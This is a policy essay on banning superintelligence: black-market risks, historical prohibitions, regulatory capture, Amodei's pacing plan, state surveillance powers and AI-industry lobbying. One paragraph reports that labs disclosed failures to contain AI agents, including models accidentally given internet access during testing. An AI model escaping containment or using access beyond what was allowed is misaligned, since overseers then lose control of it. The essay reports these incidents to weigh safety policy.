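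Finding staff would probably be harder than finding money. In *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people might share results through an underground network, but guess that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations. If 50,000 people have the relevant skills, 50 would remain undeterred, probably scattered over several countries. But a ban would put many skilled people out of work at once. Western governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed, and set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A treaty could fund something similar for a few thousand AI researchers at little cost.

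### What people would still want to buy

People would still want AI after a ban, but existing models could meet most of that demand. Under Prohibition, the legal alternative to beer contained at most half a per cent alcohol, and few drinkers liked it. Someone who wanted help with programming or a medical question would have a much better legal alternative if today's models stayed on sale, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. The Sanders-Casar bill could remove that alternative, because its list of precursor traits may cover current models. People would then have a reason to buy access to them illegally.

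Bans also differ in where buyers go. Caulkins (2025), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, notes that bans on surrogate pregnancy send customers to places where it is legal. A national ban on superintelligence would probably have the same effect. A British company that wanted a stronger model would not need an illegal supplier at home if it could rent the model from a legal supplier abroad. Caulkins recommends that governments assess the likely illegal market before enacting any new prohibition, and the drafters of the British and American bills could usefully do so.

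Selling an illegal frontier model to the public would be very difficult. On Scott Alexander's assumptions, training a next-generation model costs about $25 billion. To recover that at $20 a month, a seller would need more than 100 million subscribers for a year, any of whom could be police. A developer who instead kept the model private and used it for fraud or hacking would also have trouble recovering the cost. The analysis company Chainalysis estimates that ransomware gangs worldwide took in only a little over $1 billion in 2023. That would pay for a model like those of a few years ago, and criminals can already download such models for free.

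Some developers would not need a profit motive to defy a ban. The Mindplex writer believes that creating superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people in the AI industry with similar views might keep working even if it were illegal. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows what committed believers can do. It recruited trained chemists, built a factory for the nerve agent sarin in its own compound, and killed at least 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, although the police already suspected the sect. But its attempts to make biological weapons failed, despite ample money and years of work.

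### Whether the illegal product would be more dangerous

Bootleg liquor was worse than legal liquor partly because its makers had no inspectors and no reputation to protect. An illegal AI laboratory would also lack both. It could not hire outside testers or ask other companies for advice, and fear of arrest would encourage it to hurry.

That matters only if legal developers could have made a superintelligence reasonably safe. Belrose thought they probably could, arguing that developers can examine and adjust every part of a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that current methods would produce a lethal superintelligence whoever used them, there is no safe legal product for the black market to displace. The objection is strongest for people between these positions, who think a careful company would probably keep control and a careless one would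 not.

### Published and stolen models

Open-weight models are the critics' best evidence, because an illegal developer could start with one and skip much of the expensive work. DeepSeek made R1 by training its earlier model, V3, further. Scher and colleagues estimate that roughly three-quarters of the computing behind R1 had gone into V3, which anyone can now download. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do the rest in a little over three weeks. Police would have trouble enforcing the MIRI treaty's limit on further training if developers used small clusters.

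The United States once tried to control the spread of strong encryption software by treating it as a weapon and requiring a licence to export it. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 1996 without bringing charges. A contributor to *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the rules made exporting such software illegal without preventing it. A law against copying existing AI models probably wouldn't prevent copying either.

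A superintelligence ban would be easier to enforce than alcohol or drug prohibition, because it has to stop people from making a model that does not yet exist. It would also stop companies from publishing stronger models, so illegal developers would be left with the best one available when the ban began. The longer governments wait, the better that model will be. The best open-weight model is only a few months behind the best proprietary ones.

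Thieves could do better than that by stealing models that the leading companies have not released. A ban would not remove those models from the companies' servers, and a single dishonest employee could copy one. Governments could require companies to delete their strongest models or store them under military-grade security, but neither would help if someone had already taken a copy.

A single violation would matter more under a superintelligence ban than it did under Prohibition. Prohibition could tolerate some bootlegging because its purpose was to reduce drinking, and each bottle did limited harm. A superintelligence ban that stopped 70 per cent of developers could still fail completely if one of the others succeeded. But small illegal projects are harder to combine in AI than in alcohol. A hundred bootleggers with ten barrels each supplied as much drink as one with a thousand, whereas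 a hundred secret groups with 100 chips each could not train the model that one group with 10,000 chips could, unless they linked their machines. Secret groups would also be afraid to share discoveries, so several would waste time solving the same problem.

### Criminals and secret state projects

A government that broke the ban would avoid most of the obstacles in the table. It could pay for the chips, connect the building to the grid, order scientists to take part and keep the police away, and it would not need customers. PauseAI relies on Western control of the chip supply to stop uncooperative states, but that control would not stop the United States, and smugglers have already taken large numbers of chips into China. Secret state development is therefore a much more serious worry than an underground laboratory, and Mindplex weakens its case by grouping North Korea with hackers and drug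 cartels.

A former British defence secretary, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, answers that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. This is true of a government that believes the technology is uncontrollable, but one that thinks its own scientists could control it might cheat on a treaty, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

Secrecy would probably make such a project less safe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, argues that such incidents are a reason to improve testing rather than to pause. At Anthropic and Meta, testers had accidentally given models internet access, and other companies could check for the same mistake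 once they knew about it. A secret project would not publish its accidents, and its staff could learn from accidents elsewhere only if others were still allowed to do similar work.

Nuclear history gives some idea of how governments behave without outside scrutiny. In September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the secret Soviet plant at Mayak. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people but did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. Democracies have kept similar secrets. In December 1949, the American plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine in a military experiment, and people living downwind found out only in 1986.

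AI development is only partly open today, however. Britain's institute tests models only with the companies' consent, Anthropic limited what METR could publish, and armies already do AI work in secret. If a ban pushed research into secret laboratories, some scrutiny would be lost, but less than if today's laboratories were fully open.

A ban would also reduce the number of projects. Suppose ten legal projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If a ban left a single secret project, that project would have to be about eight times as dangerous as each legal one to match that risk. It might be that dangerous if its staff were hurrying to beat a rival they wrongly suspected of cheating. The calculation would also favour the critics if most of the legal projects would never have reached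 superintelligence, because the ban would then remove little danger.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals and human cloning

Alcohol and heroin suit the critics' argument because so many people can produce them. By contrast, a fairly small number of chemical companies made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later to end it almost entirely. Smugglers then brought thousands of tonnes a year into the United States in the mid-1990s, often labelled as recycled CFCs, which were still legal. By some accounts, only cocaine was more valuable contraband in Miami. Even so, the world has phased out about 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, and the ozone layer is recovering.

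Illegal production began again years later. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that annual emissions of CFC-11, one of the chemicals, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against the producers, and emissions soon fell.

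The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a treaty can survive smuggling and cheating when a few producers make most of the supply. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence. The violators' emissions of CFC-11 were only a few per cent of the world's peak emissions and did correspondingly little damage, but a violator who built a superintelligence could do enormous damage at once. Monitoring stations can measure CFC-11 in the air, yet scientists still took about six years to report the violation. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, whereas AI companies could keep selling their existing models, but investors have paid for much more than that.

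A ban on human reproductive cloning has to control a small number of practitioners rather than a small number of factories. Dozens of countries have banned the practice since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. Clonaid, a company linked to a religion that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced evidence. Scientists have refrained even in the United States, which has no federal law against human reproductive cloning.

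Bans are only part of the reason for this. Hardly anyone wants a cloned child, and the technique usually fails. When Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys from body cells, in work published in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy births. Scientists would also lose their careers for trying it on people. Cloning shows that professional disapproval can hold back a technology when there is little money in it, but AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

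A single practitioner can break such a consensus. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His punishment probably discouraged others, but the public learned of the experiment only after the twins had been born. Police enforcing a superintelligence ban would have to find the developer before the work was finished.

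## The charge that a ban protects today's leading companies

Some critics see an alliance behind limits on AI, in which people who fear superintelligence make the moral case and the leading AI companies profit. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) to explain why some regulations last. Baptists backed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers backed the same laws because they then had Sunday's customers to themselves. The usual name for this is *regulatory capture*, meaning rules shaped by or for the firms they govern, to the disadvantage of competitors or the public.

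A rule can protect established companies in four ways. Complying may cost a small company a much larger share of its revenue than a large one. Licensing may keep newcomers out. A freeze on development may leave today's leaders permanently ahead. Limits on open-weight models may remove cheap competitors to paid ones. Most critics who complain of regulatory capture have testing and licensing in mind, so it is not obvious how much of their complaint applies to a ban.

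### Compliance costs and licences

Suppose that testing, audits and security cost every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.5 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion, but half for one with $100 million. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026, so it would pay less than 0.1 per cent. A large company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its rivals more.

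In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because each firm has a great deal at stake while each customer loses too little to organise against it. He expected industries to seek control over new entrants and substitute products. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let any new trunk airline start since Congress created the board in 1938. The theory works less well for rules that an industry opposed but failed to stop, such as American limits on lead in petrol.

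Some of the best measurements of how regulation affects competition come from European privacy law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. It found that the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, led about a third of the apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with tools for advertising and measuring traffic. Concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent in the week after enforcement began, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook, but the overall increase had disappeared by the end of the year.

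These results transfer poorly to frontier AI. The privacy law covered apps that one person could write in a few weeks, and a modest legal bill is a good reason for such a developer to give up. In frontier AI, the shortage of chips and capital already keeps nearly everyone out. A $50 million compliance bill would add only 0.2 per cent to Scott Alexander's $25 billion figure for a next-generation model, so any company that could raise the $25 billion could pay the bill too.

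The app study is more relevant to the many small companies that adapt existing models for particular customers, if the rules cover them, though legislators can exempt them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That protects small companies, but a company that had just crossed the revenue threshold could suddenly lose about 10 per cent of its revenue to a $50 million cost. Exemptions can also become less effective as training costs fall. If a law covers any model above a certain capability, and the cost of reaching that capability falls about fourfold a year, then in less than two years a company with $100 million could train a model that costs $1 billion to train today. The law would then cover companies that its drafters had meant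 to exempt.

Getting a licence involves delay as well as expense. A new company with enough money for a year would spend a quarter of it waiting three months for a decision, while an established company could rely on income from its existing products. The charters in the Sanders-Casar bill could put new companies at the same disadvantage.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's criticism

The current argument about capture mostly concerns a plan that Anthropic's chief executive published on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law that would slow it instead. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its main provisions. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.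 Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as an employee. A much more capable new model could not help improve its successors until a waiting period had passed. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

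Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, writes in *AI* that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. In a second article, Parekh says the plan comes close to a "license to train".

Amodei had already called for a slowdown on 12 September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. The September call had no legislative text, and their support for it does not necessarily extend to the November plan. OpenAI's own proposal of 30 November, for limits measured by perplexity, gives the government no role.

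David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. In 2025, he had already accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on "fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Vice-President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

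Some critics outside the right share this suspicion. Writing in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah favours regulation but does not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026). Karpf points out that Amodei is asking for a slowdown while his own company is winning (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Karpf adds in a shorter post that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

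Sacks's point about small custom models is weak against the plan as written, which covers frontier models and the companies that make them. His point is stronger if the exemption for smaller models doesn't last. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and modify. A regulator who shared that worry would want to extend the rules to the developers Sacks has in mind.

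The charge applies least to the waiting period, which would bind whichever company had just built the most capable model. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader with a three-month advantage could lose most of it. If regulators measured "significantly greater capabilities" against models already in use, the second company to reach a given level would not have to wait at all. The charge applies better to capability limits, because a company that has already paid for strong safeguards could meet the limits while a newer rival was still building its own safeguards. Mandatory evaluators would also cost Anthropic little extra, since it already has them.

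Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leaders and give smaller competitors an advantage. Two other parts of his plan, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, support this claim. States could go further than the federal government in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm. A company seeking protection would normally want one federal law that overrides the states and shields it from lawsuits. However, fifty sets of state rules would be harder for a small company to follow than one.

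Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the essay appeared. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company. But the price had been volatile since the listing, and investors may have doubted that Congress would pass anything.

In September, Sacks proposed instead that the companies slow down on their own and "stop pretending" they needed permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). A voluntary slowdown has its own capture problem, because competitors who agree to hold back better products are behaving like a cartel. American antitrust law may forbid such an agreement for that reason, and the companies have asked Congress for an antitrust bill. Amodei's main argument for legislation is that a single company's defection could put the public at risk. Karpf adds that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the evaluators, are effective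 only because the government can impose serious penalties.

### The frozen market

Advocates reply that a ban would not protect the leading companies, because it would forbid their main ambition, which is to be first to build superintelligence. Licensing, by contrast, would let them go on building. Leahy and Alfour point out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all said publicly that they are working on superintelligence.

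The leading companies could still profit from the business that remained. Under the MIRI treaty, they could keep selling their existing models, while any new model would have to stay within 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times that much compute. A new company would have to compete against much larger models than it could legally train. Without a ban, it might make up the difference with better methods, but the treaty also restricts research on those, so the leading companies would keep their advantage for as long as the ban lasted instead of the usual few months.

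The leading companies would also save the money they now spend competing to develop more capable models. Suppose a company takes in $60 billion a year, spends $30 billion serving its customers and $25 billion developing its next model, and so earns $5 billion. If a ban ends the development spending and nothing else changes, it earns $30 billion. Even if competition then cuts its prices by a third, it takes in $40 billion and earns $10 billion, twice what it earned before the ban.

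The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising may have protected the leading tobacco companies. In 1969 American tobacco companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress exempted their agreement from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971. The companies had been spending heavily to win customers from one another, and the ban made it much harder for a new brand to become known. E. Woodrow Eckard concluded in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991) that the ban had weakened competition.

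The comparison with tobacco companies is limited because they were giving up an expense, whereas a ban would take away most of what AI companies' investors have paid for. A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 15 times the yearly revenue it was earning three months later. According to Karpf, the company has spoken of a potential market worth $30 trillion, more than 450 times that revenue. AI companies could sell existing models to many more customers, but hardly enough to justify such figures. The leading companies are therefore unlikely to secretly want a ban, and Amodei's opposition to a pause is consistent with that.

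A ban could still leave today's leading companies better placed than any newcomer, whether or not they had wanted it, and they would then have a reason to defend it. Companies making comfortable profits from old models might argue that safety research was not yet good enough to lift the ban. Stigler's theory fits this situation fairly well, since a few firms would gain a lot from keeping competitors out.

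### Open-weight competitors

The prices the leaders could charge in a frozen market would depend largely on open-weight models. Any company with enough chips can host one, so hosts compete on price. In January 2025 DeepSeek, which had published R1's weights, charged $2.19 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of the model's output. OpenAI was then charging $60 for the same amount from o1, a model of similar ability.

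Sacks has accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would eliminate open-weight competitors. Kahn reports Amodei's reply that he wants to leave room for such models while addressing their particular risks, and that they only partly spread economic power because running them still requires expensive hardware. Any licensing law faces the difficulty that once an open-weight model is released, its publisher cannot withdraw it or monitor how people use it. If a licence requires either, no open-weight model can qualify, even if the statute never mentions them.

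A flat ban would protect today's leading companies less than a strict licence would. The best open-weight models would stay in circulation, a few months behind the paid ones, and the gap would not grow. Under a licence that no open-weight developer could obtain, only the paid models would keep improving.

| Source of protection | Flat ban | Licensing | Timed slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs | Fall mainly on owners of large chip clusters | Heavy for small developers unless the law exempts them | Small if only the most advanced models must wait |
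| Barriers to entry | Newcomers cannot train models as large as those on sale | Depend on how quickly and fairly the regulator decides | Low, unless the companies run the slowdown themselves |
| Frozen ranking | Lasts as long as the ban | Licence holders can still overtake one another | Followers may catch up |
| Open-weight models | Existing ones remain, a fixed distance behind | May fall further behind | Little affected if they face the same wait |

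The complaint about regulatory capture is therefore strongest against a licence with high fixed costs and no exemptions. Against a flat ban, the complaint is mostly that the ban would freeze the market. It is weakest against a slowdown that a regulator imposes on whichever company is ahead.

### Power in the hands of governments

Keeping companies from controlling the rules gives governments more power, which some critics fear more than corporate influence. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) objects that under Amodei's plan officials could block a model's development without showing that the model posed an imminent danger. The conservative outlet also doubts that an agency would judge safety better than the developers, who admit that they understand little of what happens inside their models. Regulators of aircraft and medicines, by contrast, have decades of accidents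 to learn from. A similar objection applies to a ban, which leaves officials less discretion over individual models but requires them to keep a register of chips, monitor researchers and perhaps screen people's conversations with AI.

Governments already use what control they have over AI. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises, this was one reason the British government began studying how much the country would lose without access to the best American models. A treaty that put nearly all large data centres under American and Chinese supervision would give those two governments much more leverage of this kind over everyone else.

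Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse the treaty's powers but think the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that it could control, they argue, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. Leahy and Alfour quote the head of an AI company who names AI companies as a possible threat to existing governments. On this view, a ban prevents the greatest concentration of power and gives people time to build institutions that could handle it.

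This is a good answer to someone who expects developers to control a superintelligence, since that person has to say who should be in charge of it. It adds little for people who share MIRI's view that current methods would produce a system nobody controls. It also leaves out the tyranny that existing models make possible. In his earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warned that a surveillance system could work out the intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information. A ban would leave governments with models that could do some of this, along with new monitoring powers to supply those models with data.

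Those powers might also outlast their purpose. Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty would not be unprecedented because the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear publications. But the nuclear secrecy rules that Congress introduced in 1946 are still in force. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set several of them to expire at the end of 2005. The National Security Agency later used one of these to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which the public learned only from a leak in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the power lapse in March 2020, more than 14 years after its original expiry date.

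Lifting a ban could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues suggest a single, globally monitored development project as one condition for lifting the ban they propose. More people would oversee it than oversee a private company, but whoever ran it would have no competitor.

### Rules that would limit both dangers

Legislators can reduce the burden on small companies by charging fees in proportion to training costs and using the proceeds to pay for tests. A deadline for licensing decisions would limit delay, as long as a late decision did not count as approval. Amodei would let several private organisations carry out the tests under government inspection. This would make it harder for one agency to favour a company, but developers could choose the most lenient tester, so the inspectors would have to compare the testers' results.

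If a ban froze the market, a government could tax the leading companies' extra profits or require them to sell rivals access to their models on fair terms. Requiring access has a precedent in a 1956 antitrust settlement, which made the Bell telephone company license all its existing patents without royalties. Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that this produced a lasting increase in innovation in other industries but none in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut competitors out. Sharing the models themselves would go further, but a secret developer could steal one more easily if more companies held copies.

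Scher and colleagues propose limiting state power through multilateral control, narrowly defined authority and transparency. To keep authority narrow, a law could bar police and tax authorities from using anything inspectors learned that was unrelated to illegal AI work. It could also require a court's approval before anyone read a researcher's messages. Adding members to the treaty's two-country council would reduce American and Chinese control but slow its decisions.

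An expiry date is the most obvious protection against powers that linger, and the phone-records case suggests that it does eventually force a vote. But if the whole ban expired on a known date, companies would stockpile chips and prepare to race. It would be better to keep the prohibition in place and have only the surveillance powers lapse unless legislators renewed them every few years. The other country would still worry at each renewal, because a vote against renewal would end its ability to check for cheating.

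## Investment and lobbying as obstacles to passing a ban

Some leading AI companies might do well if a ban froze the market, but their investors have paid for growth, so most of the industry would probably fight one. Critics conclude that no legislature will pass a ban. It would cause large, obvious losses for a few companies and their shareholders. Everyone would benefit from a smaller chance of catastrophe, but nobody could identify a disaster that the ban had prevented.

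The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a ban were worth $10,000 to each of America's roughly 270 million adults, or $2.7 trillion in total, and cost shareholders $1 trillion. The country would gain overall, but an adult who spent a month campaigning would barely change the odds, and would get the same benefit by staying at home if others succeeded. An investment fund that bore 5 per cent of the shareholders' loss would lose $50 billion, so it would have good reason to hire lobbyists.

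Opponents also have the easier task, because they only need to stop a bill once. An American bill usually has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then past the president. With a 70 per cent chance at each stage, it would have a 17 per cent chance overall. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy disputes in Washington. The side defending existing policy usually won, but the side with more money did not win noticeably more often. In most of the disputes, policy had not changed four years later, though when it did change, it tended to change a lot.

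### What investors would lose

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together that is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. By late October, these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. A company with a 30-year lease on a data centre has to pay the rent even if the law bars it from training new models there.

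Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 gave many more people a direct stake in the company. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above that price.

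A ban that left existing products legal would destroy only part of that value, because Anthropic could keep selling its current models. Nobody knows what share of the $1.75 trillion depends on models better than today's. If it were 60 per cent, the ban would remove about $1 trillion and leave $700 billion. If it were 30 per cent, the loss would be about $525 billion, and if it were 90 per cent, nearly $1.6 trillion.

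The loss also depends on how legislators draft the ban. The Sanders-Casar bill's list of precursor traits may cover current models, which would put the remaining $700 billion at risk too. A bill that clearly protected existing products would still meet fierce opposition from companies trying to build superintelligence, but the many businesses that only host or adapt today's models would have less reason to join them.

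The American economy as a whole has less at stake than these sums suggest. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has so far raised US output by about 0.3 per cent. The effect is small because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the stock-market boom, the total is about 0.6 per cent. By comparison, output fell by about 4 per cent in the 2007–2009 recession. A sudden collapse in share prices could do more harm than the boom did good, especially if companies had borrowed heavily to build. Still, Furman's figures suggest that the country could afford a ban, and that the main economic obstacle is who would bear the losses.

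### Lobbying in Washington

AI companies are spending much more on lobbying than they used to. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

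These amounts are small for companies of this size. Meta spent roughly $1 on federal lobbying for every $6,000 of its planned capital spending. On the 60 per cent assumption, a rise in the chance of a ban from 1 to 5 per cent would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $42 billion, thousands of times what the company spends on lobbyists in a year. Companies may spend little because each benefits from the others' lobbying, which is Olson's problem on a smaller scale. They could spend far more if a ban looked likely to pass, so today's spending is a poor guide to how hard they would fight one.

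It is also impossible to tell how much of the money relates to a ban, because American companies must disclose the subjects they lobby on and the total they spend, but not how much they spend on each subject. Project On Government Oversight cites a count of at least 99 AI bills before Congress in October, and the same lobbyists work on chip exports, data centres and government contracts.

### Election spending and the November results

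Companies and wealthy donors can spend unlimited amounts on American elections through *super PACs*, political committees that may not coordinate with the candidates they support. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and their leading investors and executives gave more than $180 million to such committees and to groups that hide their donors. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by the time of the vote.

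Most of this money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", a claim that overlooks Public First.

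The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. In June's Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

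Little AI money then went to close races. Shortly before the November election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

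These defeats may weaken the industry's influence over Congress more than the loss of seats alone would. Leading the Future copied its methods from the cryptocurrency industry, whose committees supported many candidates who were sure to win and spent heavily to attack a few opponents. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes much of those committees' leverage to lawmakers' fear of their dominance. A senator who has just watched them lose has less reason to vote the way they want.

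### Opposing regulation and opposing a ban

None of the main contests was about banning superintelligence. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The RAISE Act regulates frontier developers but lets them keep building. The $79 million is therefore evidence of a fight over regulation and should not be counted as money spent against a ban.

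| | Leading the Future | Public First | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light rules and one national law | Stronger safeguards | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |
| Main backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic | Private donors |
| Election spending | Yes | Yes, but not with the company's own donations | No, because it is a charity |
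| Likely view of a ban | Against | Unclear, though Anthropic's chief executive opposes stopping development | For |

The industry is divided on ordinary regulation, and Anthropic's money offsets some of its rivals', but the donors behind both networks would have similar financial interests in opposing a ban. Advocates also have money. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. But American law bars charities from spending on candidates and limits how much they can lobby.

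### What voters want and how much they care

Advocates answer that the public is on their side. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

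Support seems to fall when a poll question names a remedy. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, but only 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be good. A ban goes much further than a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute asked about something close to a ban in 2025, and 64 per cent of American adults said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or at all. But the institute campaigns for that policy, and people may answer differently after hearing that a ban could cost them money or help China.

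People can also answer a poll without giving anything up, so the issues candidates campaigned on are a better sign of what those candidates think will change votes. AI was a newly prominent issue in 2026, but mostly because of job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centres helped shape key races.

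Some of the anger over data centres could help a ban, which would need to control the large ones anyway. But a voter who objects to a noisy building and a higher electricity bill will be satisfied if the company builds somewhere else or pays for its own power, and neither remedy would make superintelligence less likely. President Trump offered roughly these remedies in September, when he said technology companies would make "massive contributions" to the communities around their data centres.

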